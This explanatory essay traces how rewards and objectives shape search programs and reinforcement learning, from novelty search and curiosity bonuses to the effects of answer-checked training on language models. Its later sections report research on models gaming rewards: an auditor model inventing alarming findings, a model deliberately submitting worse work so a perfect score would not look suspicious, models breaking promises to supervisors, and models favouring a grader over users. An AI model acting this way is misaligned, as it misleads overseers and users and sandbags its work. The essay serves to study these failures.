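A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that grips harder when someone pulls their fingers apart. To escape, they must push their fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck. In *Abandoning Objectives*, the computer scientists Lehman and Stanley (2011) use the trap as an example of a *deceptive* problem, one where a program that follows its score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time.

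They studied *evolutionary algorithms*, which imitate natural selection. Such a program makes a population of random candidates, scores each one, and copies the best with small random changes, then repeats the scoring and copying many times. In their main experiment, each candidate was a small neural network that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the exit. The shorter the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the exit, the higher the candidate's score.

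The harder of the two mazes had dead ends that came close to the exit. The real route first led well away from the exit, so the dead ends were local optima. A robot at the end of one scored well, and small changes to its behavior tended to lower its score.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the distance to the exit. It scores a robot by how far its final position is from the final positions of other robots:

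ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the new robot's final position and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest positions where other robots have finished. The other robots come from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 meters along a corridor. With ordinary distances, a robot that stops at 2.5 meters scores 0.5. One that stops at 9 meters scores 6.5, because its two nearest neighbors are 6 and 7 meters away. It gets this score whether or not the exit is nearby.

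Rewarding novelty differs from wandering at random because once a few robots have hit the nearest wall, hitting it again earns very little, and only robots that get past it score well. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a two-legged robot learning to walk. If it is scored on how far it falls, it may become very good at falling, whereas a robot scored on novelty soon runs out of new ways to fall and has to stay upright for a while to do something new.

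They ran each method 40 times on each maze, and also tried choosing which robots to copy at random.

| What the program rewarded | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average robots tested | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending close to the exit | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Ending somewhere new | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 | not given | 4 |

On the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the exit worked no better than choosing them at random. Novelty search also produced simulated two-legged robots that walked farther than those evolved under a score for walking.

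But novelty search's success depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them from the hard maze, robots could score well for novelty just by heading into empty space in slightly different directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the ordinary score solved it in 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The success of novelty search also depended on how the researchers measured novelty. They compared robots by their final positions, which suits a task about reaching a place. When they compared robots by their distance from the exit instead, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in very different parts of the maze can be equally far from the exit, so the program did not count important discoveries as new. The measure didn't have to be precise, though. A version that distinguished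 only 16 regions of the maze still worked, at about a third of the speed.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) suggests that searching for a fixed objective "may ultimately limit what can be achieved". It also argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps in deciding what to try next. That seems right for many ambitious goals. For example, a score that counted only malaria cases prevented would be zero for nearly every early step toward a vaccine.

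The maze experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the first of these claims. Lehman and Stanley always wanted a robot to reach the exit, and they checked whether each one had. They gave up a bad proxy for progress. A person who wanted only to leave the maze would also turn around at a dead end, because she would know she can't walk through the wall.

### Rewarding curiosity

Novelty search compares many short-lived robots with each other. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to get a similar effect within the life of one program by adding a bonus to its reward:

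total reward = task reward + β × curiosity bonus

The number β sets the weight of the bonus. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a form of artificial curiosity in 1991, and Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, credits him with the first formal methods for it. Some later versions reward the program for encountering things it failed to predict, some for getting better at predicting its surroundings, and some for reaching goals it has set itself.

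Animals also seem to explore for its own sake. Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and would cross an electrified grid to do it. Evolution probably built this curiosity in. Some psychologists thought animals learned to explore because exploring had led to food, but children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned this.

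A curiosity bonus helps most when points are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key to score any points. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), by Yuri Burda, Harrison Edwards and colleagues, reports that a program given this bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens beat the average human score.

Rewarding curiosity can also leave a program stuck. A program rewarded for surprise could watch random static forever, because it can never learn to predict it. Rewarding improvement in its predictions avoids this, since static earns no reward once the program stops improving. Another bonus rewards *empowerment*, roughly how many different outcomes the program can reliably bring about. Belikov points out that a program could collect this bonus while staying in one small area with plenty of options.

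Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Agent-centric learning* that curiosity may teach a program a lot about one environment but little that is useful elsewhere. They imagine a program in the game *Minecraft* that gains control over its surroundings by building a wooden fortress suited to a forest. The fortress is no help when the program moves to a desert, though knowing how to build would be. This is a thought experiment, but it shows that exploring widely in one place doesn't guarantee flexibility.

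### Archives of stepping stones

Novelty search kept an archive of past behaviors so that robots couldn't earn points by repeating them. More recent systems keep archives to return to old candidates and build on them.

The best-known example among programs that rewrite themselves is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its name refers to Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on programming problems instead.

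The system started with a simple coding agent, a program that used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read, write and run code. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive. That agent studied records of its performance, proposed an improvement and edited its own code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

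The system was more likely to pick agents with high scores, but less likely to pick those that already had many children. Suppose an agent's chance of being picked were proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent with a score of 40 and seven children would get 40/8 = 5, and an agent with a score of 20 and one child would get 20/2 = 10, so the system would pick the lower-scoring agent twice as often. The real rule was more complicated but had a similar effect.

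The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another benchmark, Polyglot. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a program that rejected every change that lowered its score would have discarded them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, so that each new version built on the latest working one. The system made very little progress on SWE-bench. One bad change could make all later improvements harder, and it had no way to go back to an earlier version.

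This comparison shows the benefit of being able to return to earlier versions more than the harm of aiming only at a score. The program without an archive wasn't aiming only at its score, since it kept its latest version even when that version was worse.

The full system also relied heavily on its benchmark score, and this doesn't seem to have made it narrow. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. When the researchers replaced its language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench problems, compared with 19% for the starting agent using the same model. Aiming at one benchmark led to improvements that also helped on another benchmark and with another model, such as better editing tools and making several attempts at a problem.

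Later systems have changed what the score measures and what the program can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how productive all its descendants are. An agent that does badly itself can still earn credit if its descendants do well. The Darwin Gödel Machine had fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a newer system, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure it uses to improve itself, and reports gains across several kinds of task.

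### Choosing a reward for a limited learner

A program can also have trouble learning from its score even when the score is perfectly accurate. A soccer coach who wants only to win the league will probably still praise ten-year-olds for passing well. Wins are too rare, and depend on too many things, for a child to learn from them which passes were good.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied this as the *optimal reward problem*. They separate two numbers that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. *Fitness*, F, is how the designer judges the program's whole life. *Reward*, R, is what the program learns from while it is alive. The problem is to find

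best R = argmax over R of E[F(h)], where h is the history of agent A learning from R.

"Argmax over R" means the R that makes the expression after it as large as possible, and E means the average over the environments the agent might face. The designer tries each candidate reward for the agent's whole lifetime, measures the agent's fitness, and keeps the reward that led to the highest average fitness.

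The designer can try F itself as the reward, so the best R can never do worse than F. For an agent with no limits, the best R can't do better either, because learning from F would already lead the agent to the behavior that produces the most fitness.

A bounded agent has a limited lifetime, foresight and memory, so it may never find the best behavior. Learning from the score F may leave it with poor behavior, while another reward might lead the same agent to behavior that scores higher on F.

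### Why a hungry program should mind being thirsty

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this with a program that moves around a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. Each time the program eats, it stops being hungry for one step and gains a point of fitness. Drinking earns no fitness, but eating fails while the program is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, or after about ten steps on average.

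The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave the program these rewards at each step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The program is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. Being thirsty lowers its reward by an extra 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one included some penalty for thirst, even though the researchers judged the program only on how often it ate.

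How the program learns helps explain this. It keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each step, it moves that estimate toward the reward it just received plus 0.99 times its best estimate for the next situation, so the reward from a meal affects the estimates for earlier actions one step at a time.

Suppose the food is six moves from the water, and the program is rewarded only for eating. After its first meal, it raises its estimate only for eating. Each later successful trip extends the credit back by one move, so drinking gets none until the eighth successful trip. Many trips also fail, because the chance of walking six steps without getting thirsty again is only 0.9⁶, about 53%. If the program is also penalized for thirst, its reward improves right after its first drink.

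The best penalty was 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range of penalties did better than none. Under some other reward functions, the program spent far less time thirsty but ate too seldom. If its builders make water too rewarding, the program seeks water at the expense of food.

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues put two boxes on the grid. The boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of each life, and after that they contained food that escaped unless the program opened a box and ate at once. The best reward function penalized opening boxes slightly less than other actions while the program was hungry. Programs with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which added nothing to their fitness. When the food appeared, they had already learned to open boxes, while programs that learned only from eating still had to learn how.

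### What happens when the limits go away

The clearest evidence that these extra rewards make up for a program's limits comes from a simulated bird. It looks for worms in three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it, and it plans as if what it sees now were all it needed to know. It therefore expects worms where it has found them before.

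Singh and colleagues compared a reward given only for eating with one also given for doing things the bird hadn't done recently. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) measured the same birds over much longer periods, and added a bird that could keep track of where it had already looked and use this in its planning.

| Bird | Worms in a life of 10,000 steps | Worms per 10,000 steps over the long run |
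|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Acts at random | 60.5 | 60 |
| Rewarded for eating and for variety | 408.7 | 745 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | not tested | 1,153 |

The bird that learned only from eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because it kept waiting for worms that weren't there. The reward for variety largely fixed this, but a better memory fixed it more completely.

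Sorg and colleagues also let the bird see the worm at all times and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that couldn't plan at all acted randomly under any reward. One that could plan eight steps ahead could always see how to reach the worm, so it did best with a reward only for eating. The reward for variety helped birds between these extremes, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead would have. As a program gets smarter, the benefit of extra drives may therefore first grow and later disappear.

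Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument about people by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. If people fully understood how the world works, they would have the most descendants if that were all they wanted. Since they don't, they have more descendants if they also want food and sex for their own sake.

A designer can keep adjusting the extra reward while the program runs. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that does this using the program's experience, while the designer's own goal stays the same.

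### One learner for each need

All of these programs combine their rewards into one number before learning from it. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested keeping the rewards separate.

The program moved around a grid with a different resource in each corner. It had four internal levels, like blood sugar or hydration, which fell steadily unless it found the right resource. It had to keep all four close to a target of 5. If it stayed on one resource, one level would eventually reach its target while the other three ran down.

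One version used a single neural network that learned from a combined measure of all four needs. The other had four smaller networks, each learning from only one need. At every step, each network rated the possible moves, and the program made the move with the highest total rating. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable numbers, so neither had an advantage in size.

The combined learner did better when the researchers made it act randomly for a long time at the start, but the four-part learner matched or beat the best combined learners with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues think this is because different needs direct the program's behavior at different times. When it looks for food, the network responsible for water also gets data from a new place. The four-part learner also reached stable levels sooner, while the combined learner overshot its targets at first.

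Halfway through, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the program had experienced. The four-part learner kept the other three levels steady, while the combined learner let them drift and didn't clearly recover.

The formula for combining the needs may explain part of this. The combined learner's reward was the fall in the square root of the sum of the four gaps between level and target, each raised to the fourth power. If one level is off by 1 and the rest are on target, correcting it lowers this measure from 1 to 0. If another level is stuck 15 above its target, it adds 15⁴, or 50,625, to the sum, and the same correction lowers the measure only from about 225.002 to 225, so the reward for looking after the other need is about 1/450 of its usual size. If the researchers had added up the four gaps instead, a stuck level wouldn't have had this effect.

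Both versions received all four levels as input, so both had to handle the unusual value of 20, which makes it more likely that the combined reward caused the problem. But the environment was simple, and the combined learner was also trying to meet all four needs, so the experiment is better evidence about how to organize several goals than about whether to have them.

### The single score behind the drives

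Someone who thinks a single goal is enough can reply that each of these programs served one. Singh and colleagues kept whichever reward led to the most eating. Lehman and Stanley ended a run when a robot reached the exit. Zhang and colleagues reported a benchmark score, and Dulberg and colleagues added up how far the four levels were from their targets. In each case, an outer process with a fixed standard chose or judged everything the program did. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that a program with a curiosity bonus is still maximizing one number.

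In this sense, the experiments show how to pursue a single goal well. The optimal reward problem doesn't require that goal to be broad or sensible. If F counted paperclips, the best reward for a limited program might still include a bonus for exploring.

But the designer and the program are different agents, and a designer with one goal may do best with a program that has several. The program's extra drives can also persist after they stop being useful. The best reward for the worm-eating bird put nearly seven times as much weight on variety as on eating. If worms started appearing in only one corridor, that bird would probably keep visiting the others, while a bird that wanted only worms and understood its world would stop. The second bird might also explore without any drive for variety, if it could work out that information would help it find worms.

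### Can one number express every goal?

Some researchers object to the single number itself. The *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of one reward signal. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe a 2023 theorem by Michael Bowling and colleagues about exactly when this is true. An agent's preferences fit a reward of the usual kind if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

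- The agent can compare any two outcomes.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which it prefers.
- Its preferences have no sudden jumps as probabilities change slightly.
- It treats delay in a consistent way.

Hamidi and Deacon accept that having many drives doesn't break these conditions. A formula can combine the drives and give water more weight when the animal is thirsty. They think the difficulty comes from needs with lethal limits, which work more like rules to obey than quantities to increase.

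Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average daily risk of death to 1% or less. It can stay home, forage, or choose between them by tossing a coin each day. We could combine food and risk into one score by subtracting λ points for each percentage point of risk.

| | Average food | Average risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Forage every day | 10 | 2% | 10 − 2λ |
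| Toss a coin | 5 | 1% | 5 − λ |

Under the 1% rule, tossing the coin is the best of these options. But its score is always halfway between the other two scores, so no value of λ can make it the single highest-scoring option. This goal breaks the third condition, because mixing in some safe days makes an unacceptable plan acceptable.

The example is mathematically sound, but an animal could do without such a rule. If it tried to maximize a single number, the total amount it eats over its whole life, it would already avoid unnecessary risks, because it would lose all its future meals if it died.

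Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution breaks the first condition, because nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. This is a less convincing objection to the reward hypothesis, because evolution isn't choosing between grass and grasshoppers, and a grasshopper may still be able to compare all of its own options.

In 2022, Miura proved a stronger mathematical result, that several separate rewards can express some goals that a single reward can't. This limits which goals an agent with a single reward can have. It doesn't show that the agent would be bad at pursuing a goal that a single reward can express, such as maximizing the number of paperclips.

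Hamidi and Deacon make a broader claim that comes closer to the idea that a single objective is self-limiting. They think that optimization works well when the problem is clear, but that coping with unforeseen problems also requires a search for novelty with no objective. They don't test this, and the maze experiments support it only in part. Novelty search nearly always solved the hard maze when its outer walls were in place, but it failed 95 times out of 100 in the open version, where there were endless new places to go.

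## What narrow rewards do to the abilities of language models

The simulated robots and birds in those experiments began with almost no knowledge, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal by predicting text from an enormous number of books, websites and programs. Developers can then train it on a very narrow reward, such as one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. If narrow rewards produce narrow abilities, this training should reduce the range of things the model can do.

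### One point for the right answer

Researchers call this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, because a simple program can check each answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup. The model gets a math problem, writes out its reasoning and ends with an answer. The checker compares the model's answer with the known one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code on a set of tests. No person has to grade the answers, so the model can practice on thousands of problems.

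The model usually attempts each problem several times. Suppose it gets three of eight attempts right. The average reward is 0.375, so a correct attempt scores 0.625 above average and a wrong one 0.375 below. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, none scores better than the others, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

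The reward covers nothing else, so an elegant proof earns no more than an ugly one, and the model loses no points if it gets worse at writing letters.

### Does practice in math wear away other abilities?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. Most models that did well in math failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. The training method was the best predictor of whether the gains carried over. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained to copy worked solutions often lost some.

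These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same math problems, using a different method for each. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The other wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers.

| Test (scores in %) | Original model | Copied solutions | Rewarded for answers |
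|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (math) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The rewarded copy beat the original on all 12 tests in the study, including those unrelated to math. Some of these gains may not reflect new abilities. A model whose planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after practicing math probably had some ability to plan already, and may have mainly learned to finish with a clear answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training runs mostly improved formatting, but that over another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% under a lenient check that ignored formatting. Still, Huan and colleagues'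 results show no sign that rewarding only math damaged other abilities.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on math, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They then tested skills that the training hadn't covered, such as opening drawers. Reinforcement learning left these old skills almost unchanged, while training the models to copy examples produced similar gains on the new task only by weakening the old skills.

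The difference seems to come from how far each method moves a model from where it started. In one experiment, a small network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose the network answers an even image with "2" 30% of the time, "4" 20% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. The smallest correction is to drop the odd answers and keep the ratio between the even ones, which gives 60% and 40%. Reinforcement learning tends toward such small corrections because it can only strengthen answers that the network already gives. Training by example might instead teach the network to answer "0" for every even image, which is equally correct but a much larger change.

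The size of this shift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which set of examples would require the smallest shift, and a network trained to copy those examples forgot even less than one trained by reward. So a model trained on narrow rewards keeps its other abilities because it changes so little, but such a small change may also mean that it isn't learning much.

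### One attempt or a hundred

Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems on a single attempt, while pass@100 measures how many it can solve given 100 attempts and someone to pick out a correct answer. Training can raise one score while lowering the other.

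| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, easy problems | 40% | 80% |
| Success per attempt, hard problems | 3% | 0.2% |
| pass@1 over the whole test | 21.5% | 40.1% |
| pass@4 | 49% | 50% |
| pass@100 | 98% | 59% |

After training, the model solves nearly twice as many problems on the first attempt, but it has nearly lost the ability to solve the harder half of the problems. The original model solves almost every problem within 100 attempts.

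The rewards make this kind of trade-off likely. With eight attempts per problem, the original model gets at least one success on 98% of the easy problems but only 22% of the hard ones. Training therefore mostly reinforces whatever works on easy problems, and this can make the model less likely to use the rarer approaches that hard problems need.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover across several families of models and in math, programming and questions about images. Trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the originals overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Guessing alone doesn't explain the originals' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the hardest problems that the models solved on one test, and found at least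 one sound solution for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

Later studies have mostly agreed that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 problems that a model solved only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them when given 64 attempts at each. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern for factual recall. Training made facts much easier to recall in a few attempts, but the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256.

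*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that pass@1 also depends on how much text a model may write before it has to answer, so a model can raise its score just by finishing in time. The paper counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finished all eight attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. It concludes that such gains are rare.

The loss at high k can be small. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), 200 steps of training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, a drop that would equal one problem on a test of 30.

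### Fewer ways of being right

Training may leave a model with fewer ways to solve even the problems it can still solve. Suppose a model uses method A in six of ten attempts and method B in one, and both always work. Training reinforces A six times and B once, so the gap in how often the model uses them grows, although A is no better than B.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured variety among a model's correct solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, one measure fell from 0.59 to 0.38 after ordinary training. It also fell on the other five tests, though only from 0.48 to 0.44 on olympiad problems. Variety is hard to measure. One training method designed to preserve it scored 0.99 on this measure for another test, but did worse than the original model on a second measure of variety. Goodhart's law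 may also apply to attempts to fix the narrowing.

A model may stop using a method because it never starts it or because it can no longer carry it out. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) separates these causes and attributes the narrowing mostly to the first. If that is right, the trained model resembles the people in Luchins's water jar experiment, who could measure the water with a short method but kept using a long one.

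This is the best evidence so far that rewarding one thing can narrow a system's reasoning, even when the system is judged on its own task. But much of the narrowing comes from what developers chose to reward. Suppose method A works on 60% of problems and method B on the other 40%, and a model can't predict which one a problem needs.

| How the model chooses | pass@1 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses A | 60% | 60% |
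| Uses A 60% of the time and B 40% | 52% | 76% |

A model rewarded for single attempts should always use method A. If it is rewarded when either of two attempts succeeds, it should mix the methods, ideally 60:40. Both rewards are single numbers, but only the second encourages variety.

Some researchers train models directly on pass@k. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as one of three common remedies, along with penalizing models for giving too much probability to a single next word and changing the training data or schedule. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) instead uses *replay*, which brings earlier solution types back into training. Its replay methods beat eight alternatives on both accuracy and variety across five kinds of task, each with several correct solutions.

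### Can the training add anything new?

Some results from 2026 challenge the conclusion that this training only sharpens what a model can already do. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that, after training, a model could solve a fair number of problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before. The total didn't reflect this gain because the model also stopped solving other problems, which the paper attributes to too much training on problems the model could already do. Training only on problems where all eight initial attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult tests.

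Other studies also found that the choice of problems matters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at pass@128 only when the model had seen little of the task before and the practice problems were just beyond what it could do. Yue and colleagues tested math and programming, which models have usually seen a lot of. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills in a way it had previously failed to in 512 attempts, but only if it already had each skill. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training in stages.

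Whether reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities or only sharpens them also depends on what came before it, according to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026). In that paper, applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K.

The clearest gains come from models that search for information over many steps. *KARL* (2026) trained such a model in three rounds, and its best score among k attempts improved at every k. After the third round, the model's best of two attempts beat the original model's best of 16, which is hard to explain as sharpening alone.

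Some of this disagreement is about what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which training expands a model's abilities only if the trained model can solve a problem that the original couldn't solve in any number of attempts. By that standard almost nothing is new, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their original models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts.

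But on long tasks, a model can need far more attempts than is realistic. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. The model could already do each step, but for practical purposes it has gained the ability to complete the proof. Pass@256 on short problems can miss this kind of gain. Most of these studies also used fairly small models and much less training than the largest companies can afford, so they are weak evidence of a ceiling.

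Learning something new may itself weaken a model's other abilities. Models often write their reasoning in odd or apparently nonsensical language after this kind of training. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that this happens on tasks where the wanted behavior can't be drawn out of the original model. He also proved that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. Clear writing was one of the abilities that the training didn't reward. Losing it mainly hurts people who want to check the reasoning, since the model may still get the answer right.

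### When the score rises and the work gets worse

Rewarding a model for answers that can be checked works unusually well, because a correct number in math, for example, is close to what people actually want. Most tasks need a proxy for what people want, and a model can exploit it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they rewarded it for correctly identifying a hidden behavior, it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

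*Over-optimization* happens when training continues past the point where the proxy is useful, so the true score falls while the proxy keeps rising. Suppose an audited model has four real faults. The auditor gets a point for each fault it reports, but each false report wastes as much of an engineer's time as a real one saves.

| Faults reported | Reward | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
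| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |

Reward and value rise together for the first four reports, and anyone watching only the reward would have no reason to stop. Developers often limit the problem by penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behavior. Shenfeld and colleagues note that this penalty also reduces forgetting.

Rosu and Wang instead had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. Half the training used models with nothing to find. The small auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, ahead of 68.0 for a much larger model, and rarely raised false alarms. It was still trained to increase a single number, as it had been under the earlier rewards, which produced only a convincing imitation of a competent auditor.

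Capable models can hack rewards too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models obtained the correct answers to a task and deliberately submitted something worse, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Doing this takes a fairly good understanding of the situation. Hacking can still limit what a model learns, because if it can pass tests by skipping them, it gets no practice at writing code that works.

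### Does cheating spread?

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in models that discovered how to cheat in the company's own training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes that result and reports some of the same effect outside Anthropic's systems.

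*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by contrast, describes a model that learned several cheats and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but didn't start misbehaving more broadly. One difference is that this model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while Anthropic's experiment also trained models on *synthetic documents*, invented texts that plant particular information in a model. Cheating probably leads to broader misbehavior only under some conditions, and researchers are still working out which.

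When misbehavior does spread to tasks where no score is at stake, the spread suggests that training changed the model's general conduct rather than giving it a single goal. A model whose only goal was a high score would have no obvious reason to misbehave on those tasks.

### Working for the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure the motive more directly. A model that tries to do what its users want behaves the same as one that tries to please its grader, as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, the researchers needed cases where the grader rewarded something other than what users wanted, and the model had to believe that this was so.

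They did this with thousands of synthetic documents. One copy of a model read that its grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code while users preferred single ones. Another copy read the reverse. Either kind works equally well, so the model had no practical reason to favor one. The measure was

grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

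A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero. The documents had to mention both parties, because a model that read only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a particular party. In a test on short programming tasks, the measure identified the correct party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, while the gap between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

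The same thing happened in tests of honesty. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then couldn't finish the task without it.

| How often the model broke its promise | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it thought honesty would score well, and less honest when it thought dishonesty would. In another test, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 because a stray note in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers.

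Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking*. Their companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model can cheat out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering what the grader rewards. A model that does try to satisfy the grader may work honestly because honest work scores best.

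Training on checked answers may not always produce reward-seeking. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project, however, and the two training runs may have differed in many ways.

### One motive for every task

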